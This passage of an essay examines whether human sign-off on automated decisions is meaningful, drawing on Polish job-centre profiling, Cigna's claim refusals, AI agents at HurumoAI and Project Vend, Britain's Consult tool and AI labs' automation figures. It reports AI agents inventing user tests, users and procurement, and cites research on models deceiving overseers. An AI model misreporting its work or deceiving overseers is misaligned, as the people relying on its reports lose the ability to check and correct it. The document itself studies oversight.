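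The button pressers also worked without colleagues or critics. A bus company can compare itself with companies in other cities, and an opposition politician or a journalist would want to find the nine refusals that turned out well. Such comparisons and critics could correct a false belief that someone working alone would keep. But colleagues can also reassure one another, and a director may find it harder to doubt a belief that her board shares.

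The experimenters at least showed people the real results. A student could see the light for herself, while the bus director may see only a report from the system that chose the plan. A student who suspected that her button did nothing could also test it by not pressing it for ten rounds. The director would have to explain herself to the board if she tested the system by refusing ten proposals in a row.

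## Human signatures on algorithmic decisions: Polish job centres and the insurer Cigna

From 2014 to 2019, a computer program sorted unemployed people in Poland into three categories, and a job-centre clerk could accept or reject each result. At the American health insurer Cigna, a program picked out claims to refuse, and a doctor signed the refusals. Unlike many people in the button experiments, the clerks could change the result by rejecting a category, and the doctors could presumably have stopped a refusal by declining to sign. But they may not have known enough, or disagreed often enough, for their approval to mean much.

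### Twenty-four answers and three categories

The Polish labour ministry introduced the program in May 2014. According to Privacy International's *Poland profiles unemployed to determine access to job search assistance*, a person's category determined which help they could receive, such as vocational training or an apprenticeship. The researcher Jędrzej Niklas explains in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* that job centres couldn't afford to help everyone, and that the ministry hoped to get better value for money by sorting people.

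The program used 24 pieces of information. Clerks collected eight of them at registration, including age, gender, disability and length of unemployment. The rest came from an interview at the computer, with questions that sounded open but had fixed answers. For example, a clerk who asked about the main obstacle to returning to work had to match the reply to one of 22 options. According to the Eticas Foundation, the answers measured how far someone was from the labour market and how ready they were to enter it. The final score determined the person's category. The shares in the table come from Niklas, in *Profiling the unemployed*.

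| Category | Typical member | Share of the unemployed | Help available |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Educated, active and well qualified | 2% | Training vouchers or money to start a business |
| II | Short of skills or education, but promising | 65% | The widest choice and most of the resources |
| III | Facing chronic disease, disability or addiction | 33% | Very little in practice |

*Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that about a third of unemployed people therefore formally lost access to most job programmes. The law introducing the computer program gave people no right to learn how it had assessed them, challenge its decision or demand that a human intervene, although many complained under general administrative law.

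### Why clerks rarely disagreed

The ministry originally intended the program to advise clerks, who would have the final say. But it also wanted job centres to decide cases more uniformly, and every override made the decisions less uniform. Early statistics suggested that clerks overrode the program in just under 1 in 100 cases.

Niklas gives two reasons. Clerks mostly lacked the time to consider cases in detail, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision. They could blame the computer for a wrong category they had accepted, but had to defend their own judgement whenever they rejected the computer's choice.

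Clerks may also have trusted the score, though trust probably explains less in Poland than in some other cases. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2020) describes the score as a supposedly neutral and purely technical tool. People sometimes trust machines far too much. In an experiment at Volvo Cars, almost 30 per cent of participants let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object, according to The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*. But in the Polish government's own evaluation, 44 per cent of job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted the system changed, so many offices were apparently approving the results of a tool they didn't think much of.

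Earlier research on human oversight had concentrated on mental limitations that lead people to rely too much on machines. *How context matters* (2025), a study of how Polish job-centre staff oversaw the program, finds that policy, organisation, professional norms and technology also shape oversight. This fits Niklas's observation that offices used the same program very differently. In many offices the program's score effectively determined the decision, while in others it was only part of a broader assessment. Staff might sometimes adjust a decision to suit what the unemployed person expected.

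A clerk could have made such an adjustment without overriding the computer's category. If she thought a man needed training, she could have chosen a different obstacle from the list of 22 and then accepted the category that the computer produced. This would have counted as agreement in the statistics, even though she had decided the outcome. Clerks may therefore have influenced the categories more than the override rate suggests.

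The people who wrote the program's rules also steered the system, and did so much more than most of the clerks who applied them. Joanna Mazur, a researcher at the University of Warsaw, found that the algorithm differed from the law in ways that went far beyond adapting the law for a computer and pointed to political decision-making.

The program ended because of a dispute over who could make those rules. Poland's Human Rights Commissioner referred it to the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled in 2018 that parliament, not the government, should have specified in law which data the program could use. The government then decided to abolish the program by December 2019. Niklas calls the objection rather formal, and it had little to do with whether the clerks' approval was real. Under the ruling, parliament could presumably have put the list of data into law, and the clerks could have kept accepting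 99 results out of 100.

### What an override rate can show

An override rate of 1 per cent looks like evidence of a rubber stamp, but it could also mean that the computer was nearly always right. The rate depends on three things: the share of recommendations that are wrong (q), the share of those that the reviewer catches (d), and the share of correct recommendations that she mistakenly overturns (f). It is

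override rate = q·d + (1 − q)·f.

Very different offices can therefore have the same rate. The table gives three invented ones, each with 1,000 recommendations and ten overrides.

| Office | Wrong recommendations | Errors corrected | Correct results overturned | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good program, careful clerk | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Bad program, clerk who rarely looks | 300 | 10 | 0 | 290 |
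| Bad program, clerk who overrides at random | 300 | 3 | 7 | 304 |

In the top row, a clerk who agrees 99 per cent of the time is doing her job perfectly. In the bottom row, the clerk has slightly increased the number of wrong decisions, so the office would do better without her. To tell these offices apart, somebody has to count the wrong recommendations without relying on the program or the clerk.

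Poland's Supreme Audit Office reviewed the job centres and concluded that the profiling was ineffective and could lead to discrimination. Single mothers, people with disabilities and people in rural areas were more likely to end up in the third category. This makes it hard to believe the program was right 99 per cent of the time, but doesn't show how often it was wrong.

A high override rate doesn't prove good oversight either. The car parts merchants mentioned earlier overrode their software most of the time and reduced profits, while Alibaba's packers departed from their instructions far less often and sometimes improved on them.

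Even a low rate of changes can matter to the people affected. If clerks changed just under 1 in 100 categories, nearly 1,000 of every 100,000 unemployed people could apply for different help because a clerk had rejected the computer's choice. The clerks steered the outcome in those cases, even if they had very little influence on the rest.

### Fifty refusals in ten seconds

In 2021, the American doctor Nick van Terheyden had a blood test for vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". A Cigna medical director, a doctor who reviews claims for the company, signed the letter. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), an investigation by the non-profit newsroom ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, explained how such letters came about.

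Insurers normally have a nurse screen a claim and a doctor review it before refusing payment on medical grounds. According to former executives, this could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna often found it cheaper to pay for an inexpensive test. More than a decade ago, a team under Alan Muney, a former paediatrician, found a cheaper way to refuse claims by listing certain tests and treatments with the illnesses for which Cigna would cover them. Cigna called the system PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis".

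When a claim arrived at Cigna, a computer compared the procedure code with the diagnosis code. If the two didn't match, the computer put the claim into a batch for a medical director. Former employees told ProPublica that the directors refused whole batches with an electronic signature, without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said.

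According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours in total, whereas a minute per claim would have taken 5,000 hours. One medical director refused 121,000 claims in two months, which would have taken her about one 40-hour week at the average speed.

The signature still mattered because many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Cigna therefore needed a doctor to sign off on these refusals, even if it didn't need her judgement. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, she had formal authority but almost no information to use it with.

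Cigna's managers did steer outcomes. In 2014, they considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. Until then, Cigna had paid every claim for the test without review. The managers estimated that the change would lead to more than 17,800 refusals a year, save about $2.4 million and "create a negative customer experience", and they went ahead with it. A doctor who later signed one of those refusals was carrying out a decision her managers had already made.

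### Cigna's reply

Cigna rejects this account, calling the reporting "biased and incomplete". In a July 2023 press release, Cigna described PxDx as a simple process that speeds up payments to doctors. It said the software matches codes against publicly posted coverage policies and is neither artificial intelligence nor an algorithm. In its formal answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) repeated that PxDx is not an "algorithm".

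Cigna defends the process most fully in public on its web page *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*. It says that it uses PxDx for only about 50 low-cost procedures, that it automatically pays 94 per cent of the claims it checks this way, and that PxDx refusals make up less than 1 per cent of all its claims. The company adds that these refusals don't deny anyone care, because the review takes place after treatment, and that most patients pay nothing extra, because doctors in its network shouldn't bill them for a refused claim. According to Cigna, a doctor can resubmit a claim with an updated code, discuss it with a medical director or appeal.

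Cigna adds that Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health programmes, use similar checks. It says that the savings go to its clients, mainly employers, and that its medical directors have no incentive to refuse claims. It also insists that they review claims whose codes don't match. Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'* reports Cigna's position that a physician reviews claims individually and receives no more than 50 at a time.

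In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which lawyers for both sides filed in the lawsuit, Cigna said that in that review a medical director looks at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information, and approves the refusal if she agrees. Cigna called the figure of 1.2 seconds inaccurate and said its letters explain the reason for each refusal and how to appeal.

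Many of these points could be true without contradicting ProPublica. Cigna could pay 94 per cent of the claims automatically while its doctors barely looked at the rest. ProPublica does dispute the comparison with Medicare and Medicaid. It reports that their automatic system blocks wrongly coded claims but doesn't refuse payment on medical grounds.

The two sides also describe the doctor's decision differently. A second or two may be enough to confirm that a code is missing from a list, since the computer has already checked, but judging whether a patient needed a test requires knowing something about the patient. Muney said that Cigna had a right to refuse the claims PxDx identified, and that having doctors review them individually would be an "administrative hassle".

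### What the courts have decided

The lawsuit, a proposed class action by Cigna members in California, has reached no verdict. In March 2025, the US District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled on Cigna's request to dismiss it, in an *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*. At that stage a judge generally assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true. The members alleged that their insurance plans promised a decision by a medical director. As the judge described it, Cigna read the plan as letting an algorithm decide as long as a director "pushes the button". He held that this reading conflicted with the plan's plain language. He also thought doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm.

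Cigna won other parts of the ruling. The judge dismissed the members' claim for the unpaid benefits, which left a claim that Cigna had breached its duties to members and another under California's unfair competition law. He also removed three of the six plaintiffs from the remaining claims because he found that PxDx had not handled their insurance claims. A Cigna medical officer had stated that every PxDx refusal produces a separate letter and that there was none for these three, and they had no evidence to the contrary.

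By 24 August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the plaintiffs to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of a class of members. The existing schedule put the trial in November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

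It would help either court to know how many claims the medical directors took out of a batch and paid. If they did this regularly, Cigna's description of the review would be much more believable. According to the former doctors, the totals in the company's internal spreadsheet counted only refusals, so they would not include these claims.

### Who thought a person had decided?

The former Cigna doctor who described clicking and submitting knew that the signatures were empty, even if everyone else believed in them, and another called the work "very frustrating". But these doctors may not be typical, because they had left the company and were willing to speak to a reporter. Three current or former directors with very large totals didn't respond. A doctor who trusted the list may have sincerely felt that she agreed with each refusal. In Johansson and Hall's experiments, people readily defended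 choices they hadn't made.

Cigna's managers knew too. Muney told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed PxDx refusals. Another former official, who helped conceive the system, recalled thinking that it "might fall into a legal gray zone" until the company's lawyers approved it. Medical directors also received monthly scorecards showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. So others at Cigna besides the signers could see the process, while people outside the company saw only the signature.

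Regulators, too, seem not to have known how Cigna's system worked. After a reporter described it to them, Maryland's insurance officials said it raised "some red flags" and that a medical director who merely rubber-stamped the software's output would find it difficult to comply with state law.

Van Terheyden suspected that the director who signed his letter hadn't taken much care. But he complained that "someone with no knowledge of me" was second-guessing his doctor, so he still imagined a person making the decision. Randall Rentsch, one of the plaintiffs in California, says he learned from ProPublica's article that Cigna had been using PxDx.

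The three plaintiffs whom the judge removed apparently made the opposite mistake, believing that PxDx had refused their claims when the court found that it hadn't. Once people learn that some decisions are signed without a real review, they have reason to doubt the others, and a refusal letter does little to show which is which.

Poland fits the expected pattern less well. Civil society groups and the data protection authority had criticised the profiling before it began, so informed outsiders knew that a computer would score people, but they couldn't see how. Clerks must have known how seldom they disagreed with it, but Niklas describes confusion among clerks and unemployed people. It is unclear whether someone who answered a clerk's questions thought the clerk or the computer had decided.

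### Who takes the blame

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a human in this position a "moral crumple zone". The Straits Times quotes her 2019 comparison of the human to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. She wrote that the human in a complex automated system may become the part that "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities" when the system fails.

At Cigna, the director's name was on the letter, and ProPublica published the names and totals of three directors. The doctors therefore took some of the public blame for a process their managers had designed. But the class action is against the company, so the doctors have not faced legal blame so far.

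The Polish clerks feared having to answer for overriding the computer, so the safest course was to agree with it. Personal responsibility is supposed to encourage people to think about what they sign, but it apparently discouraged the clerks from doing so because they expected more trouble for disagreeing than for approving a mistake.

Some of the policies in Ben Green's 2022 study of human oversight restrict decisions made entirely by computer. Others stress that officials must be free to depart from the computer's advice, or require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that such rules shift blame and lend legitimacy to flawed systems. An agency can answer criticism of its algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final say, without showing that the algorithm is good enough to use.

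Both cases partly support Green. The clerks' right to refuse let the ministry regard the program as advice, even though they accepted its result about 99 times in 100. Cigna defends PxDx in court partly by pointing to its medical directors' sign-off. Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm before using it, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review.

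But a rule that people don't follow can still help those it was meant to protect. The plaintiffs' remaining legal claims against Cigna depend on a promise that a medical director would decide and a California law that allows only licensed professionals to issue such refusals. If neither had existed, Cigna could have openly used a computer to refuse insurance claims, and the plaintiffs would have had much less to sue over. Unemployed people in Poland had no comparable right to a human decision.

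### How outsiders found out

In Poland, the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, used freedom of information law to request details of the program. After a court dispute with the ministry, it published the interview questions and scoring rules. Some unemployed people then used the rules to get a better category, and so had more influence over the computer's decision than many clerks did.

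Cigna's practice stayed out of public view for about a decade, until former employees talked and reporters obtained internal records. According to HealthLeaders, a House committee then investigated Cigna, and a Senate subcommittee looked into the use of algorithms to refuse claims in Medicare Advantage, the private version of Medicare.

Appeals might have exposed the practice sooner, but few people make them. Cigna expected only 5 per cent of people to appeal a PxDx refusal. Ali Rogin reported for PBS News Hour that customers across American insurers appealed about 0.2 per cent of more than 49 million refusals in 2021. If five people in 100 appeal and four of them win, the insurer learns of four mistakes, and the other 95 appear to have accepted its decision.

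Van Terheyden did appeal, but another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. He then went to an independent reviewer, who read his medical record and found the test had been necessary, and Cigna paid. Human review changed the outcome here, but the reviewer had to decide whether the test was necessary, not how long the first doctor had spent on the claim. A patient could therefore win such an appeal and still believe that the first doctor had read the file.

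## Reports and summaries that AI writes for the people in charge

Former Cigna employees said the company's medical directors refused claims without opening the patients' files. Reading the files would have helped, because they held independent evidence about the patients. Reading helps less when an AI system wrote the document, because it may have left things out or made them up. At a start-up called HurumoAI, AI staff reported work they had never done, and the human founder caught the false reports because he could look at the product himself. British officials have begun using an AI tool called Consult to sort responses to public consultations, and ministers who read about a consultation have no such product to look at.

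### A start-up with one human founder

The American journalist Evan Ratliff set up HurumoAI in the summer of 2025 for his podcast, *Shell Game*, to test the claim that AI agents could run a business. *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) lists five of its agents. Kyle was the chief executive, Megan ran sales and marketing, Ash handled technology and the product, Jennifer handled human resources, and Tyler was a junior sales associate. Ratliff called himself the silent founder. He later hired a human intern, whom Megan supervised.

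Ratliff explained how the agents worked in an interview, Clearer Thinking's *What happens when your co-workers are AIs* (2026). He and Maty Bohacek, a Stanford student who researches AI, connected several software platforms so that each agent could make phone calls, send emails and write on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Each agent's memory was a document with an entry for every event since the agent's creation. Kyle's grew to about 300 pages. An agent consulted its memory whenever it had a conversation, but Ratliff couldn't tell which parts it would use.

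The agents did nothing until something triggered them, such as a calendar alert, an email or a Slack message. After that they could be hard to stop, because each reply triggered another. Ratliff once joked about holding a company offsite, and the agents exchanged more than 150 messages in two hours about venues and dates, using up $30 of credits.

### User tests that nobody ran

In *Season 2 Is Coming!* (2025), a trailer for the podcast Shell Game, Ash phones Ratliff to say that the project is on schedule. Ash reports that user testing finished last Friday with very positive feedback, that somebody called Alex has improved performance by about 40 per cent in a day, and that Sarah's marketing materials need a review by Thursday. Ratliff objects that there was no user testing and that the product has no back end, the part of the software that users don't see. Ash apologises and admits that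 it has no current updates.

The report sounded credible because it contained a date, names, a percentage and a small task with a deadline. A busy manager would normally take such details as a sign that the speaker knew the project. But the report mentioned Alex and Sarah, and none of the five agents had those names. An agent can also produce a precise figure as easily as a vague one.

Another agent told Ratliff the company had 200 users, which was also untrue. In Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up*, he says agents would phone him unprompted to describe work they had never done. He estimates that about 10 per cent of what they told him was invented.

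If a report makes ten claims, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of being false, the chance that the whole report is true is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. In practice the fabrications probably came in clusters, since nearly everything Ash said in that call was false. More of the other reports would then have been entirely true, but Ratliff couldn't tell beforehand which ones. According to Rock-Torcivia, being the only human executive made more work for Ratliff, because he constantly had to check whether the agents' work was real.

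### How an invention became a record

Ratliff originally told Kyle little more than that it was a start-up type thinking of co-founding a company. When he asked Kyle on the phone about its background, it said it had studied at Stanford and worked at two start-ups, none of which was in its instructions. The conversation then went into Kyle's memory document, so when the question came up again, Kyle found the degree recorded there as a fact and repeated it. The repetition went into the memory too.

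In most organisations, a note written at the time is better evidence than someone's recollection, because the writer probably saw what happened. Kyle's memory consisted of such notes, but for the Stanford degree, they recorded only that Kyle had claimed it.

A false progress report could spread in the same way. Once Ash had said that testing finished on Friday, its next report could describe the product as tested. If Ash had also told Megan, the claim would be in Megan's memory too, and a founder who asked them both would hear the same false claim twice and might take the repetition as confirmation.

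Outsiders could add false memories too. If a stranger reminded Kyle of a made-up trip together, Kyle would reply with many shared memories of it, and the trip would then be in the document. Ratliff says the agents fell for this every time.

### What Ratliff could check

Ratliff needed no special test to catch Ash because he knew there was no back end. In the Clearer Thinking interview, he says that code either works or doesn't, and that people can test it. After three months, the agents had a working prototype of Sloth Surf, a website that browses the internet for people tempted to procrastinate and emails them a summary. Ratliff says that he didn't write a line of its code and that thousands of people have used the site, although it has earned nothing. Tangermann notes in *Company Run Almost Entirely by AI-Generated Employees Descends Into Chaos* that it is unclear how much help the agents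 needed from Ratliff.

He told Ash that he wanted to hear only about things that were real. He also tightened the agents' instructions, for example by limiting how often each could join in a conversation. He and Bohacek tried to make the agents consult particular parts of their memories, but found this difficult. Questioning an agent about its performance didn't work well either, because it would often make up another meeting and hang up.

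He says the fabrications continued and he got used to them. The company had only five agents and one product, so he knew enough about it to recognise a false report. He was also a journalist looking for things to go wrong. HurumoAI therefore shows how convincing such reports can be to someone who knows less, but not that a founder would keep believing them.

### AI managers and AI shopkeepers

Having a second AI system supervise the first may not help. In the second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an AI agent called Claudius ran small shops in the company's offices and reported to an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash. Both used the same model and shared many blind spots. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Overnight, the two agents congratulated each other on an "infinite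 pipeline across 4 continents", but even after expanding, the business had machines in only three cities on two continents. Cash also reported revenue of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000, and gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too small. One of the most effective changes was to make Claudius look up prices and delivery times before quoting them, so that its answers relied on information from outside the conversation. The shops became more profitable but still needed a lot of human support.

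Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the project, has since built AI-run shops and cafés. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson says he doesn't think humans could do much better than the AI did with the office vending machine. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a less successful trial, in which about 25 journalists at *Fortune* asked an Andon agent called Vendo to buy supplies for a conference. Faced with dozens of requests at once, Vendo falsely noted that it had procured items, then ordered everything the night before. The supplies arrived just in time, so anyone who compared Vendo's notes with the delivery would have found that they matched, even though the notes were false when Vendo wrote them.

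Andon's AI agent Luna manages a shop in San Francisco. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) says that Luna lied about its actions in the shop, but this is weak evidence because the entry's summary is marked as AI-generated. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written the attendance policy but forgotten it, and needed a reminder to look it up. If a board read only that Luna had dismissed someone for lateness, the report would be accurate, but the board would not learn about the reminder and would probably think Luna more independent than it was.

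### Consult and the public's opinions

Before changing a law or policy, British governments often invite the public to comment. Officials read the responses and summarise the main arguments for the minister. A government team called the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence built Consult, a tool that takes over much of the reading. It belongs to a set of tools named Humphrey, after the senior civil servant in the television comedy *Yes Minister*, who often gets his way by controlling what his minister knows.

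Consult works on one open question at a time. A language model reads the answers and proposes a list of themes, which officials check and refine. The model then assigns each answer to the themes it fits. Officials can see how many answers mention each theme and read the original answers. They remain responsible for the analysis, and the minister typically receives a much shorter summary of it.

The first live trial, in 2025, used a Scottish consultation on non-surgical cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers, which had more than 2,000 responses. Officials also read every response themselves, so the Incubator could compare their results with Consult's. It reported an F1 score of 0.76 and said that the differences hardly affected the ranking of the themes. The F1 score measures how far two sets of labels overlap:

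F1 = 2 × labels in common / (Consult's labels + officials' labels).

If Consult and the officials each assigned 3,000 theme labels, a score of 0.76 would mean that they shared 2,280 and that each had 720 the other lacked. Consult's 720 are not necessarily all mistakes, because two officials reading the same responses would also disagree. The ranking can stay the same despite that much disagreement because most of the differences cancel out in the totals.

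A small but important theme could still disappear. Suppose 20 people describe injuries from the same device, and Consult correctly labels 15 of them. If it missed those 15 as well, the score would fall only from 0.760 to 0.757 and the ranking of the main themes would stay the same, but the minister might lose the most useful information in the consultation.

The list of themes also affects which concern looks most important. Suppose 600 comments are about cost and 400 are about safety. With one theme for each, cost comes first. If the list splits cost into costs to customers (330 comments) and costs to clinics (270), safety comes first. Every label is correct in both versions, so a minister who saw only the ranking couldn't tell that another list would have put a different concern first. The officials who approve the list have real influence over the summary, as long as they consider what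 other lists were possible.

The government reported that, in a later trial, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, at a cost of £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. That is about 1.6 seconds per response, which suggests that most responses got no careful human reading. The figure is close to the 1.2 seconds that ProPublica reported for Cigna's doctors, though the comparison is a little unfair because experts who carefully check a sample can learn more than someone who glances at everything.

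A minister could check the summary by reading some responses at random. If 20 of 2,000 responses were about injuries, reading 50 would give her about a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 20, and reading 200 about an 88 per cent chance. She would then have to notice that the summary didn't mention injuries. Sloth Surf is meant to save its users from watching videos, but they can still click through to them, which Ratliff jokingly calls one of its flaws. Similar links in a ministerial summary would be a useful safeguard if the minister had time to follow them.

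Most of these problems are older than AI. Ministers rarely read thousands of responses themselves, and human officials also choose themes, miss arguments and leave things out. But an official who has read the responses can object when a summary misrepresents them. If a department uses Consult to save that reading time, fewer of its officials will be able to object.

### What summaries drop and overstate

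Even an official who writes the final summary from accurate themes might ask an AI system to shorten it. In 2025, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee published a study of 4,900 summaries of scientific research written by ten language models, including ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They looked for summaries that claimed more than the original, for example by turning "the treatment helped patients in this trial" into "the treatment helps patients". The models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to generalise too broadly, and asking the models to be accurate made the problem worse.

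These models are now old, so the rates may not apply to current systems. But better models don't necessarily solve the problem, since the newer ones in the study tended to generalise more. In a summary of a public consultation, the same change would turn "most people who responded opposed the fee" into "the public opposes the fee". People who respond to consultations often have unusually strong views, so a minister could easily draw the wrong conclusion from the second sentence.

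Summaries can also mislead through emphasis. Sam Rickman, a researcher at the London School of Economics, had language models summarize real case notes about older people who needed care, then summarize the same notes with the person's gender changed. Google's Gemma model tended to describe the men's health problems more directly and to play down the women's needs, while Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference. Rickman found the bias by comparing summaries that should have been the same apart from gender. A social worker who read only one of Gemma's summaries would have had little chance of noticing it, because everything in the summary could have been accurate.

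A summary can also be fairly faithful to its source and still mislead. An unsigned summary published with a transcript of the *Shell Game* trailer describes Ash's phone call as "fictional" and draws lessons about transparency in leadership. The summary never mentions AI, but neither does the trailer, so whoever or whatever wrote it may have had no way of knowing that Ash was an AI agent. Someone who read only the summary would think Ratliff had written a drama about dishonest executives.

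### How often do AI systems misreport their own work?

Developers have begun to measure how often their models give deceptive responses. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that 2.1 per cent of GPT-5's reasoning responses in typical ChatGPT conversations were deceptive, down from 4.8 per cent for its earlier model o3. OpenAI also tested both models on questions about images after removing the images. The older model still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for GPT-5.

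This was a large improvement within a few months, but the company ran the tests itself, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested. The figures aren't directly comparable with Ratliff's 10 per cent, which was a rough impression of how much his agents invented. His agents also had long memories full of their own earlier statements, and he had told them to play employees of a start-up.

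Even if an AI system produces fewer false reports, more of them can get through if people check less. Suppose a manager receives 100 reports a month, 10 of them false, and her checks catch nine, so one gets through. If a better system produces only two false reports a month and she sensibly stops checking, both get through.

### Error, flattery and deception

An AI system's report can be false because of plain error, flattery or deliberate deception. Plain errors should disappoint the reader about as often as they please her, while flattery is biased towards what she would like to hear. Deliberate deception requires that the system has information that the report is false and gives the report anyway because of its effect on her.

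Nearly all the fabrications Ratliff describes at HurumoAI were good news, so plain error doesn't explain them well. They included claims that the product was on schedule and users were happy, and Kyle's claim that the company had raised a seven-figure investment. Training may encourage such fabrications, because people who rate a model's answers can prefer a convincing answer to an admission of ignorance. Christiano's stories show where rewarding results that look good could lead.

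Flattery doesn't explain everything the agents did. When Ratliff offered Megan the job of chief executive, Megan expressed doubts about being ready and about going behind Kyle's back. The agents who invented meetings to escape awkward questions weren't telling him what he wanted to hear. They may have been imitating office workers, who often exaggerate their progress and avoid uncomfortable conversations. Ratliff warns that small changes to an agent's instructions can greatly change its behaviour, so someone who hasn't seen the instructions can't tell how much of it is a "stage play". He was talking about other people's experiments, including Anthropic's, but the warning also applies to his own.

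Ash's apology is ambiguous evidence of deception. Ash seemed to admit having known the truth, but Ratliff had just said that the testing wasn't real, and a system that tends to agree with people would have apologised whether or not it had any information about the testing. Vendo's notes are also ambiguous. The late rush of orders shows that Vendo eventually registered what was missing, but it may have lost track of the orders when it wrote the notes.

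The best explanation of the evidence from these companies is that the agents filled gaps in their information with plausible statements, usually favourable ones. The evidence doesn't establish deliberate deception, but AI systems may still be capable of it. In 2024, the research organisation Apollo Research put several models in artificial situations where deceiving their overseers would help them reach a goal, and some of them did so. Better records might have prevented many of the made-up statements at HurumoAI, but they would help much less if a system had the right information and withheld it.

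A reader who can't check a report can't easily tell these cases apart, and may not suspect any of them. If Ratliff had been an investor who received Ash's update once a quarter, he would have heard that the product was improving and seen nothing to contradict it. The false claim about testing might have gone unnoticed until customers tried the product.

A minister might take much longer to discover a mistake in a summary. If she reads that people support a new rule when they don't, she may introduce it and take later complaints for the usual opposition to change. The people who responded to the consultation are better placed to find the mistake because they know what they wrote. If twenty of them each reported an injury and the published analysis mentioned none, any of them could notice and ask why, but they would first have to suspect that others had reported injuries too.

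## AI companies as a test case: approving agents' work and counting what AI leads

Staff at AI companies have handed much of their own work to AI agents, and they know far more about these systems than a minister who reads an AI-written summary usually does. If anyone can tell whether they still steer what such agents do, these staff should be able to. Some of the companies have begun to publish figures on how much work they delegate to AI.

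### What it means for Claude to "lead"

In September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype of its R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its Claude models perform. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. The table gives the scale's levels and the August shares, based on Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) and Raj's *AI is now building AI* (2026).

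| Level | What AI does | Share of the work |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | Anything from nothing (AL0) to less than collaboration | Under 10% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task, under close human direction | Over 64% |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task from a high-level prompt, while a human supervises | 26% |
| AL5 | The whole task, with no human in the loop | None |

In February, less than 1 per cent of the work had been at AL4. Anthropic also said that Claude was not fully autonomous on any subset of the work the company measured (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

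The levels describe who does the work, not who steers it. A researcher may change the company's direction with a one-sentence request for the right experiment, even if Claude writes all the code. Another might approve an experiment that Claude would have run whatever she had asked for. Both tasks would count as AL4.

The line between AL4 and AL5 causes a further problem because it depends on whether a human is in the loop. The bus company's director approves every timetable and has never changed one, but on this scale her work would presumably stay at AL4 as long as the company kept her there to approve it. So Anthropic's finding that nothing is fully autonomous shows that people take part in every kind of work it measured, but not that they change the results. The finding would be the same if people approved everything without changing it.

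### OpenAI's research intern

Eleven days before Anthropic published its index, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had, by its own measurements, built an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes such a researcher as a system that could set its own research questions.

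OpenAI grouped its researchers' requests by how long a person would need to complete them. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. This is better evidence of human influence than the label AL4, because someone who corrects an agent partway through has at least tried to change the result. OpenAI concludes that agents still need significant human steering, especially on complex tasks.

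An AI classifier judged whether the tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those whose outcome was uncertain. The figure therefore excludes research whose results are hard to judge, which is where a researcher could most easily be wrong about her own influence.

Researchers also have a lot to check. In mid-August, OpenAI's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in the research organisation. A researcher who only reviewed their work would have about two and a half hours to check each eight-hour day of it, and agents can produce far more in a day than a person.

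### Saying yes to an agent

Coding agents often ask the user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reportedly accept about 93 per cent of these requests. Like the Polish clerks' 99 per cent, this rate alone doesn't show whether people read what they approve.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them. Claude Code's users have many opportunities to develop this fatigue, since Anthropic reports that they average 20 hours a week with the tool.

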